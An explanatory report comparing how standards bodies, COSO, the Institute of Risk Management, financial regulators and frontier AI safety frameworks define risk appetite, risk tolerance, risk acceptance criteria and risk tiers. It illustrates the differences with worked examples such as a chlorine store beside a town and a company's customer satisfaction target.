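# Risk appetite, risk tolerance, risk acceptance criteria and risk tiers: whether the terms mean the same thing

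## What is being decided when someone says how much risk is too much?

Risk appetite, risk tolerance, risk acceptance criteria and risk tiers are terms from risk management, the practice of working out what could go wrong in an activity and deciding what to do about it. Banks, airlines, nuclear regulators and, since about 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use such terms to state a limit on risk. Stating such a limit means deciding what sort of harm or loss it covers, how likely and how bad that harm or loss may be, who will bear it, who has the authority to set the limit, and what must happen when an activity exceeds it. People often make these decisions together without separating them.

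Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take on to pursue its aims. Risk tolerance is the level of risk that someone is ready to bear. Risk acceptance criteria are rules, set in advance, for when an organisation may take a risk. A risk tier is one of several bands for sorting risks or systems, usually with a response attached to each.

The definitions of all four terms are in dispute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the names that standards and scholars give to a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk: "risk limits", "tolerability limits", "risk tolerances" and, where a company's own losses are at stake, "risk appetite". In that usage, several of the terms are interchangeable. Other writers distinguish appetite, the risk an organisation wants to take, from tolerance, the risk it could survive.

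### Two meanings of risk

Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings. In ordinary speech it vaguely means the possibility that something bad will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five more technical meanings, including the unwanted event, its cause and its probability. Two definitions from international standards matter most for limits on risk.

Safety engineers define risk in terms of harm. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is a guide for people who write safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment.

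The word "combined" does not specify a calculation. A common method is to multiply, which gives an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the habit of calling this product "risk" to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 of killing one person and a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing a thousand people both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a limit on expected deaths treats them alike. A regulator who wants to be stricter about large disasters can instead set a series of pairs, each giving a number of deaths and its permitted frequency. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators use several pairs much more often than a single one, at least for fatalities.

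The other definition comes from ISO 31000, the general guideline on managing risk in organisations, and its companion vocabulary, ISO 31073. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the vocabulary unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. A shop that orders a thousand winter coats in July runs a risk in this sense whether the winter turns out mild or bitter. Not ordering them is also a source of risk, because the shop may miss the sales.

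The definition of risk determines which of the four terms make sense. The term "risk appetite" makes sense if risk includes the chance of gain, because nobody has an appetite for a probability of injury as such. If risk means only harm, the benefits of an activity have to be considered somewhere else, and Koessler and colleagues place them in the decision about how much harm to accept.

### From an estimate to a decision

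Suppose a firm wants to store chlorine beside a town. Its engineers estimate that a large leak would kill about ten people and would happen once in 10,000 years. Together, these figures give the level of risk, which is the size of a risk expressed as its consequences and their likelihood. The firm then designs a double-walled tank, which reduces the frequency to once in a million years. The risk that remains after such measures is the residual risk. It can include dangers that nobody has identified, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, so an estimate of residual risk may be too low even when the engineers' calculations are correct.

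A threshold is a limit against which someone compares the level of risk. If the authorities allow an accident of this size no more than once in 100,000 years, the double-walled tank meets the limit and the single-walled tank does not. Koessler and colleagues cite a real example from American aviation rules, which limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. They use the term "risk threshold" only for limits of this form, stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. Comparing the estimate with the limit is called risk evaluation.

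Evaluation is one step in a longer procedure. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, set out the usual order:

1. In planning, the organisation fixes the scope of the exercise, its objectives and the criteria it will apply later.
2. In identification, it looks for sources of risk and the events they could lead to.
3. In analysis, it estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
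4. In evaluation, it compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. In mitigation, it reduces any risk that failed the comparison, and then assesses the risk again.

The last two steps form a loop, which ends when the risk is acceptable or the organisation gives up the activity.

Appetite fits most naturally in planning, alongside the objectives, since an organisation that does not know what it hopes to gain cannot decide how much to risk. The organisation also writes its acceptance criteria during planning, then applies them during evaluation. This order matters because, as Koessler and colleagues argue, companies have strong incentives to find an estimate acceptable once they have seen it, and a criterion fixed beforehand makes that harder. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed criterion also gives companies a reason to produce a low estimate. Tolerance comes late in the loop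 because the ISO definition ties it to residual risk. For the chlorine firm, tolerance concerns the danger that remains with the double-walled tank.

Tiers are used at two different points. After estimating risks, an evaluator may sort them into bands, and even a single threshold creates two. A legislator may also sort whole classes of systems before anyone has analysed a particular one, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues discuss such schemes under planning, as a shortcut for deciding which uses and dangers to examine. They warn that poorly specified categories can lead people to treat a system as low risk when it is not.

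In actual usage, the terms don't match the steps this neatly. ISO's own 2009 vocabulary grouped appetite, tolerance and acceptance under evaluation, judging by the old entry numbers kept in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

### Whose risk it is

The firm with the chlorine store profits from it, but a leak would harm people in the town. Safety regulation deals with cases like this, where the people at risk are outside the organisation and had no say in the design of the tank, so the firm cannot set the limit as it likes. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by reference to "the current values of society". Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Acceptance criteria belong to this tradition, as does the rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable",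 which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Corporate and financial risk management starts from the organisation's own gain. A bank that refused every loan that might go bad would earn nothing from lending, so its directors have to decide how much loss they will risk for how much return. The ISO vocabulary belongs largely to this tradition. Its stated scope is the management of "risks faced by organizations", and it describes appetite in terms of the risk an organisation is willing to "pursue or retain", verbs that would sound odd in a rule about deaths. Organisations in this tradition may calculate their risk-bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues explain as the risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A rich company will have a higher capacity than a poor one, even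 if both pose the same danger to a nearby town.

The traditions overlap. A bank that misjudges its appetite can ruin depositors as well as shareholders, and the ISO definition of tolerance covers outside parties with a stake in the decision as well as the organisation. Even so, how much an organisation wants to stake is a different question from how much risk it may impose on other people, even if both answers happen to be the same number.

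The difference has affected how the EU implements its AI Act. The Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international standards for AI tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use it. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the differences between the two tasks as fundamental. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a similar reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission has therefore asked the European standards bodies to write a new standard.

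### Why frontier AI took over this vocabulary

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems of the time, so what it covers changes as the technology advances. The harms that worry regulators include attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system. A company that releases a model necessarily accepts some risk, whether or not it puts a figure on it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon with its system's help. Most of that harm would fall on strangers, so the decision falls within the safety tradition. Yet private companies have so far largely set the limits themselves, with the habits and vocabulary of corporate risk management available to them.

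Governments pushed the companies towards explicit limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies undertook to set out thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported that by November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and will respond to severe risks from their models. It found that the risk thresholds in these frameworks are often implicit, so outsiders have to infer them from a company's responses, such as a delayed release. Advocates of tiers hope to bring these judgements into the open. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argues that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept".

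The borrowed terms have changed in meaning. Because the risks are hard to estimate, developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are limits stated as something a model is able to do, such as guiding a novice through making a toxin. A capability threshold is a proxy for risk and leaves out much that determines it, including how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. In ISO's usage, risk tolerance is the readiness of an organisation or an interested party to bear risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines it as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which regulators should in principle set.

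*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, uses "risk threshold" in two senses. It first defines risk thresholds as clear boundaries for unacceptable risks, and cites a United Nations scientific panel's call for shared ones. It later states that proprietary models "can tolerate higher risk thresholds" than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a proprietary developer's safeguards reduce some of the risk. If a risk threshold is a limit on harm, safeguards leave it unchanged and raise the level of capability at which a model would reach it. The second use of "risk threshold" therefore refers to a capability threshold, though the practical advice to set stricter capability triggers for open-weight models is sound.

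### Three tests of synonymy

Two terms can agree in one respect and differ in another, so it takes more than one test to show that they mean the same thing.

One test of whether two terms mean the same thing is whether they refer to the same amount of risk. If a company sets its risk appetite at losses of €10 million a year and its risk tolerance at €15 million, the terms differ for that company. If it set both at €10 million, they would agree, though perhaps only by coincidence. Some acceptance criteria don't specify an amount. Koessler and colleagues mention rules under which a risk is acceptable if the operator uses the best available technology, or if the people affected have consented. Because "risk acceptance criteria" can refer to such rules, it cannot be a synonym for a term that means an amount of risk.

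Another test is whether the terms refer to the same kind of thing: an attitude, an amount, a rule or a category. For example, a driver may feel comfortable at speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour, on a road where the legal limit is 50, in a town that classes every such road as "slow". All of these involve the number 50, but the driver's comfort is an attitude, the speed is an amount, the law is a rule and "slow road" is a category. A more nervous driver would have a different attitude under the same law.

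The remaining test is whether one term can replace the other in a rule without changing what the rule requires. Suppose a rule forbids a developer to release a model whose residual risk exceeds the developer's risk appetite. A board that wants to release the model can comply by raising that appetite. If the rule refers instead to acceptance criteria published by a regulator, the board cannot change the limit. The result depends on who sets the limit, though. If the developer writes its own acceptance criteria and can revise them at will, replacing one term with the other changes very little.

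## How do the official vocabularies define the terms?

Standards bodies and learned societies publish vocabularies of risk terms. ISO 31073, published in 2022, replaced ISO Guide 73, which ISO (2009) issued to encourage "a mutual and consistent understanding" of risk management. ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers safety, and the Society for Risk Analysis, an association of risk researchers and practitioners, has its own glossary.

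The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls a single unified set of definitions "not realistic", since earlier attempts at one failed. It allows several definitions of a disputed concept, provided that each is logical and precise, and separates the meaning of a concept from the ways of measuring it. It gives seven definitions of "risk", followed by six example measures. Risk appetite, risk tolerance and risk acceptance get only one definition each, although people dispute those terms too.

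### Appetite

ISO 31073 defines risk appetite as the "amount and type of risk" an organisation is willing to "pursue or retain". ISO has kept this wording since 2009. Aven and colleagues define appetite almost identically, as the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take on in pursuit of its values or interests.

Both definitions include the type of risk as well as the amount. An airline might accept large swings in the price of fuel but almost no extra chance of a crash, and no single figure could express both. Both definitions also apply the term "risk appetite" only to organisations. ISO uses "organisation" broadly to include sole traders, companies, charities and public authorities, so a regulator can have a risk appetite too.

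The verbs "pursue" and "retain" cover different situations. A retailer that opens shops in a new country pursues a risk because it hopes to profit. A retailer that insures its warehouse but agrees to pay the first €50,000 of any fire damage retains a risk, probably because full cover would cost too much. The ISO definition of appetite includes that €50,000 even though nobody wants the fire.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals only with harm, has no entry for appetite.

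### Tolerance

ISO 31073 defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or an interested party to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives. An interested party, or stakeholder, is anyone who can affect a decision, can be affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. The people who live beside the chlorine store therefore have a risk tolerance. The ISO definition of risk appetite covers only organisations, so it excludes these residents unless they count as one.

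Under these definitions, appetite and tolerance both apply to the risk that remains after safety measures. Tolerance concerns residual risk. Appetite includes whatever risk the organisation is willing to retain, and a note in ISO 31073 gives "retained risk" as another name for residual risk, so appetite is not limited to the risk that exists before safety measures. Once the chlorine firm has built its double-walled tank, both its appetite and its tolerance apply to the remaining chance of a leak.

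The word "readiness" is also unclear. Someone who is ready to bear a €2,000 repair bill may be willing to pay it, or may just have the savings to do so. An organisation's tolerance is very close to its appetite if readiness means willingness, but closer to its risk-bearing capacity if readiness means being prepared. According to a note, legal requirements can influence tolerance, which fits either reading.

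The phrase "its objectives" is a problem when the person bearing the risk is outside the organisation. A resident who works at the chlorine store may bear some risk for the wages, but the risk serves no objective of a resident who gains nothing from the store. If "its" refers to the firm instead, the resident bears a risk so that the firm can reach its goals, and it is hard to see why the resident would be ready to do that. The definition works much better for an organisation weighing its own risks than for the neighbours, even though ISO explicitly included them.

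Aven and colleagues define risk tolerance more briefly, as an attitude expressing that someone judges the risk tolerable. Their definition mentions neither residual risk nor objectives. It also describes a response to a particular risk, whereas ISO's definition describes a readiness that a firm could have before identifying any risk.

Guide 51 defines "tolerable risk" instead of "risk tolerance". Tolerable risk is an amount of risk that depends on society's current values, not on what the manufacturer or the individual user would prefer. In the guidance that follows, ISO/IEC list other considerations that can also determine the tolerable level, including cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. They also call for a review of the level when new technology makes improvements affordable. If an effective guard for a power saw became cheap, the tolerable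 risk from saws could fall even though nobody's values had changed.

### Accepting a risk

ISO 31073 defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". An organisation can accept a risk without trying to reduce it, or while reducing it, and must keep the accepted risk under review. The word "informed" excludes risks that nobody has noticed, which is slightly inconsistent because ISO also writes of accepting residual risks, including any that nobody has identified.

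Aven and colleagues treat acceptance as an attitude, in which a particular individual or group judges the risk acceptable. If a board votes seven to two to open the chlorine store, the company has accepted the risk in ISO's sense, but in the glossary's sense seven directors have accepted it and two have not.

Neither vocabulary defines "acceptable" or "tolerable", though both use the words. In ISO 31073, the purpose of risk evaluation is to determine whether a risk is "acceptable or tolerable". The two words might mean the same thing or different things, and no entry makes clear which. When ISO revised the definition for the 2022 edition, it removed a reference to the magnitude of the risk but kept both words.

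The Society for Risk Analysis glossary also refers to both acceptable and tolerable risk, but does not distinguish between them. Evaluation determines the "significance and acceptability" of a risk, using criteria that often cover benefits as well as risks. The entry on risk management mentions choosing a level of tolerable risk.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 states, in a note to its entry on tolerable risk, that "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" are synonymous "for the purposes of this Guide". The rest of the guide is consistent with the note. Evaluation determines whether a risk exceeds the tolerable level, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the stated purpose of determining the tolerable level is to establish what people deem acceptable. ISO/IEC reviewed and confirmed the guide in July 2025, so the note is still current.

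### Criteria and tiers

None of the vocabularies has an entry for "risk acceptance criteria". The closest entry is "risk criteria" in ISO 31073, defined as the terms of reference for evaluating the significance of risk. An organisation bases these criteria on its objectives and circumstances, and can derive them from laws, standards or policies.

Acceptance criteria are one kind of risk criteria. A hospital might also use risk criteria to decide which of ten risks to deal with first, without judging any of them acceptable. IEC 31010 (2019), a companion standard on techniques for assessing risk, separately discusses criteria for deciding whether an organisation can accept a risk, evaluating how significant a risk is, and choosing between options.

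The guideline ISO 31000 relies heavily on risk criteria but never mentions appetite or tolerance. It defines only eight terms, and none of the four compared in this report is among them. It recommends that an organisation specify the amount and type of risk that it "may or may not take", rather than a risk appetite. It also recommends defining criteria for evaluating the significance of risk. Senior managers set the amount first, to guide the development of the criteria.

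The definition of appetite also uses the phrase "amount and type of risk", but "may or may not take" refers to permission, whereas appetite refers to willingness. A bank's directors might be willing to risk €10 million on a new business but permit their staff to risk only €5 million.

Evaluation also has a different outcome in ISO 31000. The organisation compares the results of its analysis with its criteria to find out where it needs to act. It may then do nothing further, consider ways to change the risk, study it more closely, keep its existing safeguards or reconsider its objectives. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable only after trying to change the risk. An organisation could follow the whole guideline without using the words "appetite" or "tolerance".

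IEC 31010 reintroduces risk appetite and adopts the definitions in Guide 73, where appetite is an amount of risk and criteria are terms of reference. But it then lists risk appetite as an example of an organisation's risk criteria, next to risk limits and risk-bearing capacity. Another passage mentions criteria for the nature and extent of risk that an organisation can accept, "sometimes referred to as risk appetite". The wording leaves unclear whether the quoted phrase refers to the criteria or to the risk.

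The two usages are easy to reconcile. According to IEC 31010, an organisation can state such a criterion by specifying a way to measure the risk and a limit. Suppose a company's appetite is a loss of €10 million a year. Its criterion might be to estimate the loss it would suffer in the worst year out of twenty and to reject any project that pushes this figure above €10 million. The appetite is the limit, and the criterion adds how to measure the loss and what to do when a project would exceed the limit. People who call the whole rule the company's "risk appetite" are using the name of one part for the whole. This does little harm until someone changes the method but keeps the limit. If the company measured its loss in an average year instead, it could take much more risk with the same €10 million limit.

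None of the official vocabularies defines "risk tier". ISO 31073 defines "level of risk", but that means the magnitude of a particular risk, while a tier is a band that covers a range of magnitudes.

### The definitions side by side

The table shows how each document uses the four terms, with acceptance and evaluation added because the definitions depend on them.

| Term | ISO 31073 | ISO 31000 | Aven and colleagues | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
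|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | Amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain | Term absent; the organisation specifies the amount and type of risk it may or may not take | Amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take on | No entry |
| Risk tolerance | Readiness of an organisation or interested party to bear residual risk | Term absent | Attitude that the risk is tolerable | No entry; "tolerable risk" is a level based on society's values |
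| Risk acceptance criteria | No entry; "risk criteria" are terms of reference for evaluating significance | Uses "risk criteria" without a definition | No entry; mentions criteria under evaluation | No entry; the tolerable level serves as the limit |
| Risk tier | No entry | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Risk acceptance | Informed decision to take a particular risk | No entry; the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Attitude that the risk is acceptable | No entry; "acceptable risk" is a synonym of "tolerable risk" |
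| Risk evaluation | Comparison with criteria to determine whether a risk is acceptable or tolerable | Comparison with criteria to determine where to act | Comparison with criteria to determine significance and acceptability | Procedure to determine whether a risk exceeds the tolerable level |

ISO 31073 defines risk appetite as an amount, risk tolerance as a readiness, risk acceptance as a decision and risk criteria as terms of reference, so the terms refer to different kinds of thing. When ISO treats two terms as synonyms, it prints both above one definition, as it does with "interested party" and "stakeholder". It gave appetite and tolerance separate entries, so its committee presumably saw a difference between them. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary defines tolerance and acceptance as attitudes, and appetite as an amount. The only pair defined as synonyms in any of the documents is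 "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" in Guide 51, and both are levels of risk.

The difference in kind between appetite, an amount of risk, and tolerance, a readiness to bear it, matters less than it seems, because a statement about one can be restated as a statement about the other. Readiness to bear risk can be expressed as an amount, just as economists express a person's willingness to pay as a sum of money. The ISO definition of appetite already describes an amount in terms of what an organisation is willing to do. Criteria are harder to convert because some of them contain no amount of risk.

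It is harder to tell whether the terms refer to the same amount of risk, because none of these documents contains a figure or places tolerance above or below appetite. Writers who rank them must rely on another authority, such as financial regulators or COSO, an American body that publishes guidance on corporate risk management.

For one organisation and one residual risk, the ISO definitions give little reason to expect risk appetite and risk tolerance to be different amounts. If the chlorine firm is willing to retain a risk of one large leak in 100,000 years, it is presumably ready to bear that risk. The amounts could differ if "readiness" means being prepared, because a firm may be willing to run a risk whose consequences it could not cope with.

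Appetite and tolerance can also differ when the tolerance belongs to someone else. Suppose the residents are ready to bear no more than one leak in a million years. The double-walled tank, which should leak once in a million years, satisfies both them and the firm. A cheaper tank that would leak once in 300,000 years is within the firm's appetite but exceeds the residents' tolerance, and ISO 31073 contains no rule for choosing between the two.

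The Society for Risk Analysis glossary describes risk tolerance as an attitude that a risk is tolerable and risk acceptance as an attitude that it is acceptable. It does not define "tolerable" or "acceptable", so it gives no basis for comparing the amounts of risk the two terms cover. Guide 51 defines acceptable risk and tolerable risk as the same amount.

### What a definition in a standard can settle

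A definition can settle what a word means in the document that contains it and in any document or contract that adopts it. Because of the note, a committee drafting a product standard under Guide 51 cannot assume that the guide sets a stricter limit for acceptable risk than for tolerable risk.

Outside those documents, the definition is a recommendation. ISO 31073 gives preference to its own definitions where organisations manage the risks they face, but its introduction allows that a particular discipline may need to replace them with its own terms. The synonymy note in Guide 51 applies only to that guide. An engineer in a field that distinguishes tolerable from acceptable risk is therefore not making a mistake, and the note does not prove that the words always mean the same thing.

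Adopting a definition does not guarantee that people will follow it. IEC 31010 adopted Guide 73's vocabulary but still classed appetite as a criterion, and 44 of the 46 national members that voted approved the text. Such a vote shows that the members accepted the wording, though they may have understood it in different ways.

Old definitions also remain in circulation. The 1999 edition of Guide 51 defined tolerable risk as "risk which is accepted" in a given context, and the 2014 edition changed this to a "level of risk". The 2013 entry for *tolerable risk* in Electropedia, the IEC's official online dictionary, gives the 1999 wording and lists no synonyms, so readers who consult only the dictionary won't learn that "acceptable risk" means the same thing in the guide.

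People use risk tiers whether or not ISO defines them, and risk appetite can be a coherent concept even though ISO 31000 omits it. The third edition may include it. ISO is preparing that edition now, and the comment period on a committee draft closed in March 2026, according to the Serbian standards body.

No definition can settle how much risk is too much. Aven and colleagues use "normative ambiguity" to mean differing views about which values to protect and where to set thresholds. The chlorine firm and the residents, for example, could adopt every definition in ISO 31073 and still disagree about how much risk from the tank is acceptable.

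## Does risk appetite differ from risk tolerance, and is appetite a useful concept?

The official vocabularies define risk appetite and risk tolerance separately but do not rank them. Most of the accountants, consultants and financial regulators who have tried to settle how the two relate hold that the terms mean different things. They disagree about the difference, and some of their proposals contradict each other.

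### Appetite as the broad aim, tolerance as permitted variation

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint initiative of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. It publishes guidance on enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks together and as part of its strategy. Its 2004 framework defined risk appetite as the broad amount of risk that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. It defined risk tolerance as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective. COSO kept the distinction when it revised the framework in 2017. According to the Journal of Accountancy, COSO's 2020 guidance also listed the difference among the points to remember about appetite.

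*Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), a paper commissioned by COSO, describes a university facing a 10% budget cut. The university had a very low appetite for damage to its research reputation and a moderate appetite for a decline in teaching quality. Its leaders could use those statements to decide where to save money, but a head of department could not tell from them when to start worrying. The university therefore added tolerances. It would accept no fall in the number or quality of publications, and a fall of no more than 5% in students' ratings of their teachers. If the ratings fell further, it would take corrective action.

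The distinction is practical here, because staff cannot apply the word "moderate" without a figure, but Rittenberg and Martens do not keep to it. One of their examples of risk appetite is refusing to accept more than a 10% probability of losing more than a set sum in pursuit of a specific objective. One of their examples of risk tolerance is refusing to take more than a 25% chance that an investment will cost the company over half its capital. Both give a probability and a loss for a single objective, so their form does not distinguish appetite from tolerance.

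Another problem appears in Rittenberg and Martens's example of a lender. The lender's appetite is for losses on bad loans of no more than 0.25% of its portfolio, and it expects significant corrective action if losses pass 0.28%. Losses of 0.27% are therefore outside the appetite but inside the tolerance. Yet the 2004 framework, which they quote, says that operating within tolerances helps an organisation stay within its appetite. That works only if the tolerance is at least as strict as the appetite.

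The distinction between broad appetite and specific tolerance is also unreliable outside COSO's work. *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu, 2019) reports that British public services have widely used a 2004 Treasury scheme with separate appetites for the whole organisation, for delegated levels and for individual projects. An appetite in that scheme can therefore be as specific as a tolerance.

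### Appetite as a total, within a capacity

Norman Marks, a retired chief risk officer, quotes a different set of definitions, used by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in *Do You Know the Difference Between Risk Tolerance and Risk Appetite?* Ernst & Young defines risk tolerance as the most risk an organisation will take for each relevant risk. Marks interprets Ernst & Young's "risk appetite" as the overall level of risk acceptable to the organisation.

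Suppose a company's risk appetite is a total loss of up to €100 million a year, and its tolerance is a loss of up to €30 million from each of five risks (fraud, lawsuits, currency movements, bad debts and fire). The five tolerances add up to €150 million. The company can set them that high because the five losses are unlikely to all happen in the same year. If they did, each loss could be within its tolerance while the total exceeded the appetite, so a company that uses the terms this way needs both limits.

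Ernst & Young also defines risk capacity, the amount and type of risk that an organisation is able to support. Capacity is central to the 2013 principles for financial institutions from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. A bank's capacity is the most risk it can take with its resources before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. Its appetite is the total level and types of risk that it is willing to take within that capacity. The bank then uses limits to divide this total among its business lines. This arrangement works without a separate concept of tolerance, because capacity already describes what the bank can bear and each business line has its own limits.

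### Appetite as what is wanted, tolerance as what can be borne

Tolerance has a larger role in *Risk Appetite & Tolerance*, guidance that the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body, issued in September 2011. Appetite covers the risks that an organisation actively wants to engage with, while tolerance covers those it could just put up with if it had to. The guidance illustrates this with a graph of performance over time, on which three nested fans of possible futures spread out from the present. The widest covers everything that could happen, the middle one shows the tolerance, and the narrowest shows the appetite. Each fan has an upper edge as well as a lower one, since pursuing exceptionally good results might bring substantial extra risks.

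The Institute's formal definition of tolerance doesn't quite match this explanation. It refers to boundaries beyond which the organisation is "not prepared to venture", which describes a decision, whereas what an organisation could put up with depends on its abilities. The word "readiness" in the ISO definition can also mean either willingness or ability.

The Institute of Risk Management also uses the term "risk capacity" for the ability to carry risk, which depends on reputation, infrastructure, staff and knowledge as well as money. Its example is the British company GEC, which renamed itself Marconi and moved from manufacturing and defence into telecoms and internet businesses before it failed. The Institute suggests that GEC may have lacked the capacity for the move because some of its managers knew little about the new markets.

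The Institute expects appetite to be smaller than tolerance in the vast majority of cases. This is sensible advice, but it does not follow from the definitions, because people can want more risk than they can bear. Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that developed a new military vehicle and would have gone out of business without a government order. Its directors knowingly took that risk because the alternative was an almost certain slow decline. The contractor's appetite therefore included a loss that it could not survive. Marshall and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest can have the same effect, because an appetite may reflect shareholders' wishes, which may not match what the company can withstand.

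### Appetite as an inner tendency

COSO, the Financial Stability Board and the Institute of Risk Management all expect an organisation's leaders to decide its risk appetite. Hillson and Murray-Webster (2011), in *Using risk appetite and risk attitude to support appropriate risk taking*, argue that nobody chooses an appetite. They define it as the tendency of an individual or group to take risk in a given situation. It arises from people's personalities, their organisation's culture and the objectives they are pursuing. Risk attitude, by contrast, is the response people choose to a situation, consciously or not, and they can change it.

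This kind of appetite has no units. Hillson (2012), in *How much risk is too much risk?*, compares it to an appetite for food, which people express by naming something measurable, such as a steak or a salad. Decision-makers similarly express their appetite for risk by setting risk thresholds, which they then check against the organisation's capacity. Hillson uses "risk thresholds" to mean measurable limits around an objective, which need not concern harm.

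Hillson and Murray-Webster illustrate this with a simplified real case. A new analyst at an oil company proposed thresholds for an exploration project, using standard values from similar projects. The review panel found them too high, because earlier incidents that the analyst did not know about had changed the company's position on safety and the environment. The company already had an appetite, but the analyst's thresholds did not reflect it. Later, the project team began to take too many risks, influenced by possible bonuses and a macho culture. The company appointed a new leader, who changed the team's attitude and brought the project back within its thresholds.

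This account helps explain why written limits fail, since people may not follow a document that conflicts with their habits. It is less helpful for setting a limit. Attitude and capacity also influence the thresholds, so nobody can infer appetite from a threshold. A rule against exceeding the company's risk appetite would be impossible to apply, because appetite would have no figure to exceed. The company would have to use the thresholds as the limit, and Hillson and Murray-Webster accept "risk tolerance" as another name for them.

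### One customer satisfaction target under five definitions

An example in COSO's *Strengthening Enterprise Risk Management for Strategic Advantage* (2009) shows that the distinction between risk appetite and risk tolerance depends heavily on how the terms are defined. A company aims for a customer satisfaction rating of 90% and will accept anything between 88% and 95%. COSO calls this range a risk tolerance. In the same passage, quoted by Marks, COSO says the company would have no appetite for risks that could push the rating below 88%.

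COSO explains that appetite is broad and tolerance is tied to specific measures. It then uses the bottom of one measure's tolerance range as the boundary of the company's appetite, so the two terms set the same limit for that measure.

The figures describe results, not risks, because they don't include probabilities. Suppose the company is considering a cheaper call centre. Its managers expect the rating to stay at 90%, but they see a 2% chance that it will drop to 80%. The most likely result is within the tolerance. But the call centre could push the rating below 88%, so the company has no appetite for it if "could" includes a 2% chance. On that reading, the company could change almost nothing, because nearly any change might upset its customers. A usable limit would need a probability, such as no more than a 5% chance of a rating below 88% in any year.

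The upper figure is odd as well, since few companies would object to a rating of 96%. One possible reason for it is that a company that pleases nearly everyone may be spending too much on service. In another example, COSO gives a target of 98% for on-time delivery and an acceptable range of 97% to 100%, which has no effective upper limit.

With other definitions, the same figures have different names:

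| Definitions | The range of 88% to 95% | The appetite |
|---|---|---|
| COSO | Risk tolerance | A broad statement, although COSO also puts its boundary at 88% |
| Ernst & Young, as quoted by Marks | 88% is the tolerance for one risk, dissatisfied customers | The total for all risks, which the example does not contain |
| Financial Stability Board | 88% is a limit for one part of the business | The total within the company's capacity, which the example does not contain |
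| Institute of Risk Management | Tolerance, if the company refuses to go outside the range; appetite, if the range is only what it wants | A narrower range inside the tolerance, or the published range itself |
| Hillson and Murray-Webster | 88% and 95% are risk thresholds | The tendency that the thresholds express |

Under the Institute's definitions, the range in COSO's example could be either appetite or tolerance, because "acceptable" could describe a preference or a boundary. If the company would not go below 88% without its board's approval, 88% is the edge of its tolerance, and its appetite might run from 89% to 92%. If it wants to stay above 88% but could cope with 80%, the published range is its appetite.

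When the rating falls to 87%, a manager needs to know which definition the company is using. A manager who learned the Institute's definitions and hears that 88% is the limit of the company's appetite may conclude that 87% is disappointing but bearable, while one trained on COSO's example would expect to take corrective action at once.

### The case for using the words interchangeably

COSO acknowledges that people frequently use "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably. The Institute of Risk Management found many instances of this while preparing its guidance and calls it "conceptually wrong", but the practice is easier to defend than that criticism suggests.

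In 2010 the UK's Financial Reporting Council drafted changes to its Corporate Governance Code that mentioned risk appetite and risk tolerance, but it removed both terms from the final text. That text instead made the board responsible for deciding which significant risks the company should take to pursue its strategy, and to what extent. The Institute treated this wording as equivalent to risk appetite and tolerance. The Council was able to state the board's duty without distinguishing between the two.

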